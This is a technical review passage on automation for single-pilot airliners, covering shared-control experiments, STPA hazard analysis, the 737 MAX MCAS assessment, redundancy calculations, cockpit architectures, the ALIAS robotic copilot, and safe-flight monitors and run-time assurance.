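Researchers have tested ways to divide the flying after a fault instead of giving all of it to one side. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, base theirs on how much movement the controls have left. For a control input *u* with a limit *u*ₘₐₓ, the remaining fraction is:

reserve = 1 − |*u*| ÷ *u*ₘₐₓ

When the reserve reaches zero, the control is at its limit and can't correct any further. Monitoring the reserve could warn a pilot before the autopilot reaches that limit, which would partly address Rushby's complaint about handovers without warning.

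In one experiment with 15 people, including one professional pilot, an ordinary autopilot flew a simulated aircraft until a severe fault made the aircraft respond differently and with a delay. When a sound played, the person took over, using a joystick to keep a marker for the aircraft's nose on a moving target. The researchers varied when the sound played, and in one version triggered it when the reserve changed unusually fast.

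| Who flew after the fault | Delay before the alert | Average tracking error | Rise in error around the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot only | None given | 478 | Not reported |
| Person, alerted at once | 0 s | 354 | 82 |
| Person, alerted by the reserve | 1.1 s | 348 | 26 |
| Person, alerted late | 5.5 s | 383 | 216 |

Taking over reduced the tracking error by 20% to 27%. The reserve-based alert gave the smoothest handover, but its overall tracking error did not differ significantly from that of the immediate alert. Only three people tried a milder fault, and for them the timing made no clear difference to how smooth the handover was.

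The people in this experiment had nothing else to do and took over about a second after the sound. A pilot fighting a fire could not react that fast. The ordinary autopilot was also a weak comparison because it could not adapt to the changed aircraft.

In another experiment, ten people from the first group supervised an adaptive autopilot that kept flying a simulated F-16 as two faults reduced the effectiveness of the aircraft's controls to 20% and then 15% of normal. They used a lever to set how far the autopilot should relax its performance goals to preserve control reserve. Together, the person and autopilot followed the commanded altitude and speed more closely than any of three autopilots flying alone. Even when calculated from only the person's lever setting, the average reserve was 1.16 times the target, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for the autopilots alone.

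This is closer to what NGU needs, since the automation stays engaged and the pilot only has to adjust one setting. But the display showed how severe each fault was, and the participants had practised the best settings for different severities. The best results also used a separate estimate of the damage, which the computer supplied even though the design assigns that estimate to the pilot. With the same information, software could probably have chosen the lever setting too.

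Eraslan and colleagues call the work a first step and want larger studies with experienced pilots in realistic simulators. They did not compare the two arrangements with each other. A useful next test would give the pilot information that the autopilot lacks, as with the fuel leak on Qantas 32.

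## Hazard analysis and architecture when automation holds wide authority

Pilots and automation can also endanger an aircraft even when all its hardware and software work as designed. Suppose a pilot is too high on the approach and lowers the landing gear early, because its drag helps the aircraft descend. An IA system lowers the gear only as part of its landing sequence, so it treats the lowered gear as a mistake and raises it again. The pilot remembers lowering the gear and doesn't check the gear indicator lights. Unless a warning alerts the pilot, the aircraft will land with its gear up.

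Two standard methods of safety analysis, failure modes and effects analysis and fault tree analysis, would probably miss this. The first starts from a part, lists the ways it can fail, and traces the effects upwards. The second starts from an accident and works down to the failures that could combine to cause it. Both are good at finding, say, a power supply whose loss would disable two systems, but here there is no failure to list. Alves and colleagues add that the industry has never done a failure modes and effects analysis of a pilot, or a fault tree for the pilot and the avionics together.

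Alves and colleagues describe a similar conflict over altitude. While the pilot is away from the flight deck, a controller asks for a change of altitude and the system complies. The pilot returns, sees the aircraft climbing during an approach, and asks for control to descend. Both actions are reasonable given the information available to each. Alves and colleagues want the system to keep control until it has briefed the pilot and the two have agreed what to do next. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that the pilot always has the final say.

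### STPA and the landing gear

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for this kind of conflict. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed it to analyse accidents as failures of control. Every controller, human or automatic, gives commands, receives feedback, and acts on its own model of what it controls. The analyst asks when a command would be dangerous and why it might still be reasonable under the controller's model.

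Alves and colleagues tried STPA on an IA system that takes over the monitoring pilot's job of lowering the landing gear. They present the result as a demonstration, not a complete analysis.

The analysis began with the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the landing gear is not down before touchdown. The aircraft may crash or catch fire on landing if the pilots don't know this. If they notice in time, they go around, which takes time and costs money. The analysis also included such lesser losses and rated each loss by severity.

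Next, Alves and colleagues drew the control structure at two levels. The lower level shows the pilot, the IA system, the sensors, the actuators and the gear, with the commands and feedback between them. The upper level adds the organisations that train pilots and issue procedures. The team drew separate connections for the pilot and the IA system even where both give the same command. The pilot moves a control by hand, while the system sends a message over a network. New procedures also reach them differently, through a briefing for the pilot and a data load for the system. Each separate route is another way for the two to end up with different information.

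STPA then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. The table applies them to the system's commands to lower or raise the gear. (The first example comes from Alves and colleagues, and the other examples and the requirements follow the same method.)

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The system does not command the gear down before touchdown | By a set height on the approach, command the gear down or warn the pilot that it is still up |
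| Given when it is dangerous | The system raises gear that the pilot has deliberately lowered | Ask before reversing a pilot's command |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The system raises the gear in a go-around before the engines are producing enough thrust | Confirm thrust and climb before raising the gear |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The system cancels the command while the gear is still moving | Maintain the command until every leg locks, or report the failure |

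The last step is to look for causes. Alves and colleagues traced the missing command back through three layers. The system might have learned to lower the gear only under certain conditions, such as the right flight mode and sensor readings. A failed sensor might then have kept those conditions from being met. The developers might also have failed to test the sensor's reliability properly or to train the system for a failed sensor. Each layer suggests a different requirement: a fallback when an input is missing, a reliability test for the sensor, and training cases that include sensor faults. A component analysis would also have found the failed sensor, but it might not have led anyone to question the training.

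Analysts usually record unsafe commands in a table. Alves and colleagues used a tree instead, which made it easier to see when several commands led to the same hazard.

STPA has weaknesses that matter for a copilot system. It depends on the analyst's skill and imagination, and it provides no way to tell when the list of hazards is complete. It produces no probabilities, so it can't show that a catastrophe is rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Published examples mostly had one automated controller, while a cockpit with an IA system has two controllers that reason. If each can command the landing gear up, down or not at all, there are nine combinations at any moment for the gear alone, and more once the analyst considers who acted first. Alves and colleagues therefore want software to do more of the searching, simulations to expose conflicts that analysts miss, and a record of what each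 controller assumes about the other. The MIT search for gaps and overlaps between controllers has since extended STPA in this direction.

### The 737 MAX and the assumed pilot response

A wrong assumption about the pilot contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, examined how Boeing had assessed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight control function.

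The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the wing is already at a high angle of attack. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to trigger it. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

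Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. It assumed that pilots would easily recognise the stabilizer movement, counter it at once with the normal controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. On that basis, Boeing classed the condition as "major", two steps below catastrophic.

Boeing also had pilots try it in a simulator, which moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the control column grow heavier. They did not experience the other effects of a false reading, including a vibrating control column that warns of a stall and alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagree.

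Three crews met the whole combination in service:

| Flight | False reading | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the aircraft's previous flight | About 20° too high | Countered several movements, switched off the electric trim, switched it on again, then off for good | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° too high | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | 189 killed |
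| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Up to 59° above the other sensor | Apparently switched off the electric trim with the nose still trimmed down, then switched it on again | 157 killed |

None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB was concerned with that assumption, which Boeing used for flight controls on all its models. The agency stressed that judging the pilots in the two crashes was a matter for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations.

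A simple calculation shows how much depended on that assumption. A major condition may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep the resulting crashes below one in a billion hours, crews could fail to recover no more than once in 10,000 times:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Two of these three crews did not recover. Three cases can't establish a rate, but they are enough to rule out one in 10,000.

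MCAS is only a partial example of a hazard without a failure. The software did what its designers intended, but a sensor gave it false readings. On Lion Air 610, MCAS and the pilots moved the same surface in opposite directions for about six minutes. STPA would have led an analyst to ask why MCAS might push the nose down at a normal angle of attack, and what else the pilots would be seeing at the time. An analyst who shared Boeing's confidence in the pilots could still have dismissed the answers.

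The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that might accompany a fault, and change the design, procedures or training where needed. It asked the FAA to require the same of other makers of US-certified airliners and to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also recommended that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to set standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts go off together, and then to require such systems on airliners.

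Boeing changed MCAS itself. A senior FAA official told Congress in September 2019 that the new version would compare both sensors and not operate if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more (Air101, 2019). It would also act only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

The general problem has proved harder to solve. Regulators asked SAE International's development assurance and human factors committees to deal with human responses in safety assessments. Neogi and colleagues reported in May 2025 that a subcommittee had begun drafting reports on how the two kinds of specialist should work together. Manufacturers check pilots' responses by their own methods, but the industry still had not agreed on a document on how to validate them. The FAA's 2024 request for documented response times makes a bad assumption easier to spot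 but doesn't test it.

This matters more for a copilot system than it did for MCAS, which controlled one surface in limited conditions. A system with authority over the landing gear, radios, route and engines could surprise a pilot in many more ways, and each would need separate evidence of how a lone pilot responds. Neogi and colleagues expect much of this evidence will have to come from new experiments, because experience with conventional cockpits won't provide it.

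### From fail-stop to fail-operational

If assessors can't assume that a pilot will take over, the equipment has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a failure. Most current automation is fail-stop, so it shuts down when it can't handle a fault. Automatic landing in fog already requires fail-operational equipment, but only for a few minutes.

The time matters because the chance of a failure grows with it. Suppose one channel, meaning a complete set of sensors, computer and outputs, fails once in 100,000 hours. Its chance of failing during a three-minute landing, or 0.05 hours, is:

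10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

That is 5 in 10 million. Over an eight-hour flight it is:

10⁻⁵ × 8 = 8 × 10⁻⁵

That is 8 in 100,000, or 160 times as high. With two independent channels, both working at departure, the chance of losing both during the flight is the square of this figure. Dividing by eight gives the average per hour:

(8 × 10⁻⁵)² ÷ 8 = 8 × 10⁻¹⁰

At 8 in 10 billion per hour, two channels are just inside the limit of one in a billion for a catastrophic condition. The margin is too thin to survive contact with a real design. If only one channel failure in a thousand has a cause that also disables the other channel, such as a lightning strike or an overheated equipment bay, the rate of double failures from that source alone is:

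10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

That is ten times the limit.

The calculation also assumes that a failed channel recognises its own failure and withdraws. If two channels merely disagree, neither the pilot nor the computer knows which to believe. Designers often add a third channel and follow the majority, but then the loss of any two is enough to defeat the system, and there are three possible pairs:

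3 × (8 × 10⁻⁵)² ÷ 8 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

Simple voting is therefore three times as likely to fail as two channels that always detect their own faults, and it does not meet the limit. Real designs combine voting with self-checks.

None of this helps against design faults, because two identical computers will make the same mistake at the same moment. Engineers can have separate teams write different software for each channel. Alves and colleagues ask whether the equivalent for a learned system would be different algorithms, different training data or different goals, but they don't answer the question. Different models can still make the same mistakes, as they did in the AeroCopilotBench tests.

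How much redundancy a copilot system needs depends on what the pilot can still do. If the pilot is well and at the controls, losing the system is a nuisance. If sudden incapacitation occurs about once in a million hours, the chance that it coincides with a single channel that has already failed is at most:

10⁻⁶ × 8 × 10⁻⁵ = 8 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour

On these figures, random equipment failures would not be the main obstacle to having automation take over when a pilot collapses. But pilots leave the controls far more often than they collapse. If a lone pilot leaves the seat for three minutes every two hours, a single channel will fail during such a break about once in 4 million hours. That is hundreds of times too often if the failure could destroy the aircraft before the pilot got back.

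Engine controls are a partial precedent. They usually have two channels, and regulators let an aircraft fly for a limited time with certain faults in them. Alves and colleagues point out that regulators allow this because there is long experience with the equipment and each controller affects only one engine. A system with authority across the cockpit lacks that experience, and its effects are not limited to one engine.

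### One central unit or agents in each system

An IA system that stands in for a pilot has to reach nearly everything the pilot can reach. Alves and colleagues describe two layouts for this. In the "Porcupine" layout, separate wires run from a central unit to every point where the system may need to replace an existing signal. In "Remote Agents", the central unit connects through a new, highly dependable network to small agents built into the other aircraft systems.

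Alves and colleagues say that the layouts differ only in how the signals are connected. That difference affects more than the wiring, though:

| | Central unit wired to everything | Agents in each system |
|---|---|---|
| **Wiring** | One wire or more for each signal; the unit may not have room for all the connectors | One network, with a few links to each agent |
| **Fault containment** | A broken wire affects one signal, but a fault in the central unit can reach every system | An agent could reject commands outside local limits, but a network fault can reach every system |
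| **Authority** | One switch could disconnect the central unit from everything | Agents have to agree who is in control; after a network fault, some might follow the pilot and others the system |
| **Ease of analysis** | Direct connections with predictable delays, but a great many of them | Each agent is small enough to check separately, but engineers must also analyse timing and conflicting messages |

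Suppose the system controls five signals in each of 40 aircraft systems, with everything duplicated. The central layout needs 400 connections (40 × 5 × 2), while the network needs 80 links to the agents (40 × 2).

A faulty unit may send different information to different receivers, which engineers call a Byzantine fault. One agent could then conclude that the pilot has control while another concludes that the system does. To guard against this, the receivers must compare the information they received before acting on it. Alves and colleagues reviewed several aircraft incidents and found that designers had often left out such requirements.

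The network also has to carry many small messages. Alves and colleagues say the typical avionics message is 8 bytes. The smallest Ethernet message takes up the space of 84 bytes, including its overhead and the gap after it, so only about 9.5% of the capacity carries useful data. They calculate that the Ethernet-based network used on some airliners would need 24 switches to match a single SAFEbus, a data bus designed for avionics. Most of them had an interest in the comparison because Honeywell developed SAFEbus, but the arithmetic on message size is sound. Packing small messages together would reduce the overhead, but according to their report, the packing and unpacking on the Boeing 787 used so much computing power that the flight control processors ran short.

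Designers must decide separately where to process the sensor data. If each sensor interprets its own data and reports only a result, such as "aircraft ahead, two miles", a fault is easier to locate and isolate. A central computer that receives all the raw data can combine faint evidence from several sensors, but it needs more power and its software is harder to integrate.

The software needs clear boundaries in either case. Baomar and Bentley's Intelligent Autopilot System, which learned from a pilot in a simulator, used up to 14 small neural networks for tasks such as setting the rudder, with a simple flow chart to choose which were active. Alves and colleagues liked the separation but suspected that the networks were small because they left too much out. The network for fires had been trained on only one scenario. Alves and colleagues would specify what each component guarantees and what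 it assumes about the others. Engineers could then analyze the radios and the autopilot separately, but would need to analyze functions that depend on each other, such as the yaw damper and the autopilot's roll control, together. Written assumptions would also make some errors easy to spot, such as assuming that nobody else moves the landing gear when the pilot can move it too.

No architecture settles whether the pilot or the system should have final authority. Alves and colleagues imagine a pilot who has a seizure and kicks the rudder pedal hard over. The system must take control and keep it, but a system that can shut out a dangerous pilot can also shut out a competent one who is trying to correct the system's mistake. They conclude that a design can protect against a harmful crew or let the crew override a faulty system, but not both. This is true when the system can't distinguish the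 two situations. A lockout of a few seconds, after which the pilot can regain control by responding sensibly, would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because the system would still have final authority during the lockout.

### ALIAS: a robot in the copilot's seat

A robot that works the existing controls would avoid most of the wiring. The Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, produced one such design, which included a robotic arm in the copilot's place. Aurora Flight Sciences' *Robotic Co-Pilot Autonomously Flies and Lands a Simulated Boeing 737* (2017) describes tests in a 737 simulator. The company had already installed ALIAS components on four smaller aircraft types.

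Alves and colleagues studied a video of the arm at work and noticed that, while it was carrying out a correct action, another part of it pushed the control yoke forward and turned it clockwise for four seconds. The arm's makers presumably did not intend this. On a real aircraft, such a push can disconnect the autopilot. At least two airliners have crashed after someone accidentally disconnected the autopilot by bumping the yoke.

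This hazard arose even though the arm's motors, joints and software worked as they should and the movement had the right target. An analysis of the arm's commands, like an analysis of part failures, might miss it because nobody commanded the push. To catch it, the analyst would have to treat every part of the arm that can touch a control as a source of commands.

The arm was also too slow to be useful, but doubling its speed would quadruple its kinetic energy in a collision. Alves and colleagues warn that a fast arm could break a window or pin the pilot away from the controls. They suggest a shorter reach or electronic monitoring that disables the arm, but they leave open whether a robot could handle every control.

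ALIAS ultimately led to a competing system rather than the arm. Smithsonian Magazine's *Siri, Land the Plane* explains that Lockheed Martin's subsidiary Sikorsky built this version around software called MATRIX, which flew a Black Hawk helicopter with nobody on board in 2022. DefenseScoop's *Army receives first optionally piloted Black Hawk helicopter* (2026) reports that DARPA awarded Sikorsky a further $6 million in 2024 to add MATRIX to an Army Black Hawk and begin testing it.

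ALIAS ended in March 2026, when the Army received that helicopter, an experimental fly-by-wire model called the H-60Mx. DARPA (2026) says the Army will use it as a flying laboratory for flights with a reduced crew or no crew. A Sikorsky executive quoted in Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (2026) says the Army's aim is to "mature and qualify pilot‑supported autonomy", so the autonomy has yet to be qualified.

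Sikorsky is extending the software to other uses. Lockheed Martin's *US Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025) describes a soldier with no training on the system who commanded a medical evacuation exercise from inside the helicopter. Military Embedded Systems' *Autonomy software to be integrated into uncrewed logistics aircraft* describes a plan to put MATRIX into BETA Technologies' MV250, an uncrewed cargo aircraft. The Black Hawk upgrades that Sikorsky proposed in October 2026 also include autonomy software, according to Aviation Week's *Sikorsky Outlines New Black Hawk Upgrade Plans*.

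A separate Army project is converting older UH-60L Black Hawks to carry cargo without a crew. Near Earth Autonomy supplies the flight system, and Honeywell is one of its partners. Ryan (2026) reports in *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* that on 19 November 2026 the helicopter took off and landed by itself in Tennessee, avoided obstacles, and followed the terrain at 300 feet. Operators on the ground sent it commands to hold from more than 45 nautical miles away. Near Earth plans more flights in 2027.

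A cargo helicopter with nobody on board avoids the hardest part of the airliner problem, since there is no crew to work against the automation or be killed in a crash. The H-60Mx is more comparable to an airliner because it can fly with pilots, so the Army will have to find out what happens when the pilots and MATRIX try to do different things.

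## Checking behaviour against independent rules of safe flight

A safe-flight monitor is an independent system that would compare the state of the whole aircraft with explicit rules of safe flight and warn when the aircraft breaks one. For example, it would warn that an airliner is about to land with its gear up, whether the pilot forgot the gear or the automation raised it. Alves and colleagues call this pervasive monitoring and think it is the only feasible way to assure automation that replaces a pilot, although they would still test each function separately.

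The monitor covers the pilot's actions as well as the automation's, since one purpose of the automation is to reduce pilot error. It does not judge whether the automation chose the best action.

Engineers use the word "monitor" for several other checks. Suppose an airliner is climbing through 12,000 feet with its landing gear still down, because a design fault made the IA system skip that step after take-off:

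| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate channels | The outputs of two identical computers | No alarm, because both skip the step |
| Input monitor for a learned system | Current inputs with those in the training data | No alarm at the moment of the mistake, because the take-off looked ordinary |
| Run-time assurance for one limit, such as height above terrain | The aircraft's path with that limit | No alarm, because the aircraft is well clear of the ground |
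| Safe-flight monitor | The state of the aircraft with rules for the whole flight | Warns that the gear should be up |

### The landing gear rule

Software that operates the gear needs detailed logic for take-offs, go-arounds and faults. A monitor can use a much cruder rule. In the example that Alves and colleagues give, the gear should be up above 5,000 feet over the ground or above 250 knots, except in emergencies:

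(height > 5,000 ft **or** airspeed > 250 kt) **and** no emergency → gear up

The monitor checks the height, airspeed, gear position and whether there is an emergency, then tests whether the aircraft is breaking the rule. If it is, the monitor raises an alarm, and the IA system or the pilot must promptly correct the problem. The pilot can override the alarm instead, but the IA system cannot. If the alarm continues, the pilot and the IA system must work out together what is wrong, or the IA system must keep flying as well as it can.

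On a normal departure the gear comes up within seconds of lift-off, so the rule has no effect. If the gear stays down, the warning comes at 5,000 feet or 250 knots, whichever the aircraft reaches first. That is late, but gear left down is not dangerous at that point, and the delay allows for ordinary variation between flights.

The rule is still too strict in some cases. A pilot who lowers the gear at 6,000 feet to descend faster would set off the alarm although nothing is wrong. The rule also does not cover gear that is up just before landing, which needs a separate one.

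The exception for emergencies should apply only when the pilot declares an emergency or the monitor establishes one from its own evidence. If the IA system could declare an emergency, a fault in that system might switch off the rule meant to catch its faults.

Alves and colleagues are inconsistent about what happens after a warning. In one part of their report, the pilot or the IA system responds. In another, the monitor itself intervenes with simple commands that keep the aircraft within tighter limits. This intervention would help if the pilot were unconscious, but it would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

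### Choosing and maintaining the rules

A fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 shows why the choice of rule matters. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the flight, from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines lost power because the tanks feeding them were empty, though there was plenty of fuel elsewhere in the aircraft. Two computers moved fuel between tanks, and the one in control was generating the right commands but could not send them.

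A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored the device's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks. This check would have given a much earlier warning and seems unlikely to trigger on a normal flight.

Alves and colleagues suggest dividing the rules into components that run in parallel. The components would share a few facts, such as the phase of flight and whether the crew is following a special procedure for, say, a failed engine. Each would combine general rules with values for the aircraft type. A small set might look like this (the gear rule is theirs, and the others adapt examples from the two papers):

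| Subject | General rule | Specific to the aircraft type | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing gear | Up above a set height or speed | 5,000 feet, 250 knots | Except in emergencies |
| Fuel | Distributed so that every engine's tank stays supplied | Tank limits | Whenever the engines are running |
| Control | Either the pilot or the system has accepted control | None | Throughout the flight |
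| Diversion | The route leads to the airport announced by radio | None | After announcing a diversion |

The rules should be written so that safe flights rarely or never break them and every unsafe flight breaks at least one. Engineers could check much of the first requirement by applying the rules to recordings of ordinary flights. The second is harder because someone has to think of each danger before writing a rule for it.

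Alves and colleagues want international bodies or safety authorities to manage the general rules, starting from material such as the FAA's handbooks. Manufacturers would be the natural source of the values for each aircraft type. Rushby wants industry and regulators to write the rules together, in a logical language that is easy to read, and update them after incidents. Rushby also warns that expert systems, an earlier generation of rule-based programs, often became hard to maintain as they grew. Starting with a few rules, as Alves and colleagues advise, would only postpone that problem.

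### Input monitors for learned systems

An input monitor learns the boundary of a learned system's training data, called an envelope, and warns when the system meets something outside it.

Suppose the training flights had flaps extended between 130 and 200 knots and retracted between 200 and 320 knots. A single envelope around all of them would accept extended flaps at 300 knots, because the data include both that speed and that flap setting, though never together. Separate envelopes for the two flap settings would reject the combination. Alves and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds such divisions, or modes, automatically. The resulting envelopes always enclose the training data, but the algorithm cannot guarantee that they are tight or that the data covered every situation the aircraft will meet.

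An input can also be inside the envelope but far from any example. The monitor may accept the altered images that fool classifiers, for example. Rushby therefore also suggests checking that the answers change smoothly over time. If a camera reports a stop sign, then a birdcage, then a stop sign again, the birdcage is probably a mistake.

In 2018 Rushby had no evidence that input monitoring worked and planned to try it. Even a perfect input monitor would show only that a situation was familiar, and the system can still make a wrong decision in one. A safe-flight monitor can catch a wrong decision that breaks a rule, without examining how the system reached it.

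### The value of a monitor that is probably fault-free

Engineers cannot normally multiply the failure probabilities of two programs, even if separate teams wrote them. Situations that are difficult for one are often difficult for the other, so the programs tend to fail together. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem when a complex main system is paired with a very simple monitor. They consider the probability that the monitor contains any fault that could make it miss an unsafe failure, rather than how often the monitor fails.

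Let *p*A be the probability that the main system fails unsafely, and *p*B the probability that the monitor is faulty. A fault-free monitor catches every unsafe failure, so one can go undetected only if the monitor is faulty. They assume the worst, that a faulty monitor misses every failure:

P(undetected failure) ≤ P(main system fails **and** monitor is faulty) = *p*A × *p*B

The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the monitor has a fault is settled before the flight begins. If both probabilities are known, a failure of the main system on one occasion does not make a fault in the monitor any more likely.

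Suppose the main system fails unsafely once in 10,000 flight hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is faulty:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

That is 1 in 10 million, a thousand times better than the main system alone. It is still a hundred times too high for a catastrophic failure condition. The result also depends on several conditions:

- **The rules are right.** The monitor must be free of faults in everything that matters for safety. A proof that its software matches its specification is not enough if the specification is wrong.
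- **Nothing shared can defeat both systems.** Otherwise, engineers must add the rate of shared failures. If a common sensor misleads both once in a million hours, the total is 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁷, or 11 times the original result.
- **Doubts about the two systems are independent.** In practice, nobody knows either probability exactly. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the task, making both probabilities almost zero, or misunderstood it, making both twice the figures above. The averages are still 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, but the average of the product is 2 in 10 million.
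- **The main system's failure rate reflects real operation.** A rate measured on easy flights could be much too low.
- **Someone or something responds safely to the alarm.** The bound covers only failures that the monitor misses. Detecting a failure does not help if there is no safe way to continue.
- **Engineers count hardware failures and false alarms separately.** The calculation is about design faults that lead to missed failures. A monitor that sounded an alarm all the time would miss nothing.

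Littlewood and Rushby think assessors could plausibly treat their doubts about a complex system and a simple monitor as independent. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, covers cases where assessors cannot assume this independence. It also considers a "quasi-perfect" channel instead of a possibly perfect one.

Alves and colleagues require much less of the monitor. They guess that it needs to catch only nine in ten of the dangerous failures that a single-pilot aircraft would add, so 90% confidence that it is fault-free might be enough. They admit to "plucking a number from the air". Justifying such confidence is a separate problem of testing and analysis.

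### Run-time assurance and ASTM F3269

Run-time assurance is the closest thing to safe-flight monitoring that has been built and flown. A trusted monitor checks a less trusted function and switches to a simpler, trusted one before the aircraft becomes unsafe. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies this to learned components, whose unexpected behaviour is acceptable as long as the surrounding design keeps the aircraft safe.

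In 2017, the standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, its first standard on run-time assurance, for uncrewed aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems more generally and offers the method as an alternative to assuring a complex function during its design.

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes a draft of that edition, which divides the work among four trusted parts. An input manager checks the data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch changes which function is in control, and one or more recovery functions keep the aircraft safe. If the complex function would normally need development level A, all four parts need level A. The complex function can then use components that lack the usual evidence, such as software from the car industry, and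 its makers can improve it without repeating the whole approval.

The designer has to show that at every point where the complex function will operate, a monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can deal with it. The designer must fill any gap or forbid operation there. The monitor also has to switch to the recovery function early enough for it to work, but not so readily that control passes back and forth between the two functions.

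One of the standard's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a recovery function takes over, and the pilot is a second backup. In another example, a DLR cargo drone ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it does not fly over people. An airliner's copilot system could not end the flight this way, and it could not rely on the pilot as a backup if the pilot were unconscious. It is also hard to say what recovery function would correct a bad choice of diversion airport.

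### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Auto GCAS is a form of run-time assurance in which the human pilot is the complex function being monitored. It entered service in 2014 on F-16s with digital flight controls, after more than three decades of research. According to Hobbs and Li, it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft by 2023. It uses no machine learning and checks its own hardware and software before requesting a manoeuvre.

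Its roll and pull-up are simple enough for pilots to understand. The pull-up is at 5g, five times the normal load. For a dive at speed *V* and angle γ, with a pull-up at *n* times the normal load, the height lost during the pull-up is roughly:

height lost ≈ *V*² (1 − cos γ) ÷ ((*n* − 1) *g*)

In a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second, a 5g pull-up takes about 210 metres. An airliner pulling 2.5g, the load that airliner structures must normally withstand, would need about 570 metres from the same dive. (Airliners rarely dive like this, but the comparison holds for gentler descents.)

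The system in a fighter can therefore wait until a competent pilot would already have acted. An airliner has to start recovering earlier, when its pilot may still be about to pull up, so the same system would either interfere more often or protect the aircraft less well.

The designers of Auto GCAS made it act late and let the acceptable level of risk vary with the mission. Its record of saves is strong evidence that a machine can protect pilots from one well-defined danger. But Hobbs and Li do not report how often the system activates unnecessarily, so the record does not show how much that protection disrupts flying.

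More recent tests have combined several dangers. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of uncrewed aircraft for use over cities. The safety software ran independently of the untrusted autopilot and estimated risk during flight. It could start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or leave that to a pilot.

The American defence company Shield AI (2025) reports test flights of a system with several monitors. During these flights, an aircraft caught between terrain and traffic on its right turned left and climbed, avoiding both. The company planned to offer the system to customers by mid-2026 and left civil certification requirements for collision avoidance to a later phase. The tests did not amount to approval of the method for airliners.

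### Objections

#### The monitor also needs a correct picture

A monitor that misjudges the height or the phase of flight will apply the wrong rule. Alves and colleagues want the monitor to assess the situation independently of the IA system. They say that making it capable enough for every critical situation yet simple enough to verify is a "daunting challenge".

Rushby replies that checking is much easier than doing. For example, a self-driving car has to find its lane, but its monitor only has to check that nothing is in the way. Rushby thinks such monitors would "surely" have prevented three fatal crashes of self-driving or partly automated cars. That is plausible for the Uber crash, where the sensors detected the pedestrian. It is less certain for the crash where a Tesla did not detect a truck crossing its path, because the monitor would have had to detect the truck too.

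Some checks on perception need only a map. From a car's position, software can work out that a petrol station should appear on the left and a mailbox on the right, then check that the vision system reports them. Signs beside a taxiway could serve the same purpose for an aircraft. Such a check would reveal that the vision system had stopped working, but not that it had overlooked a vehicle.

#### Shared sensors can mislead both systems

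On Air France 447, a monitor using the same blocked airspeed probes would have received the same bad data as the autopilot. Alves and colleagues would allow the monitor to share sensors with the IA system as long as it interprets their data differently, which protects against some mistakes. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by software that mishandled false spikes in angle-of-attack data. A monitor with its own method of rejecting spikes might have avoided the error, but one that received the processed data would have repeated it.

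Different software cannot recover information that a blocked probe never supplied. For rules where missing information could be catastrophic, the monitor needs another source, such as angle of attack to check airspeed. Not every rule needs new sensors. For example, a landing gear rule can compare height from a radio altimeter with height calculated from air pressure and a terrain map.

#### Rules conflict in emergencies

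If the landing gear jams down after take-off and the only safe route crosses high ground, the aircraft has to climb, so the gear alarm may come on and stay on. The pilot can override the alarm, but an IA system flying with an unconscious pilot cannot, and nothing the system does to the gear will help.

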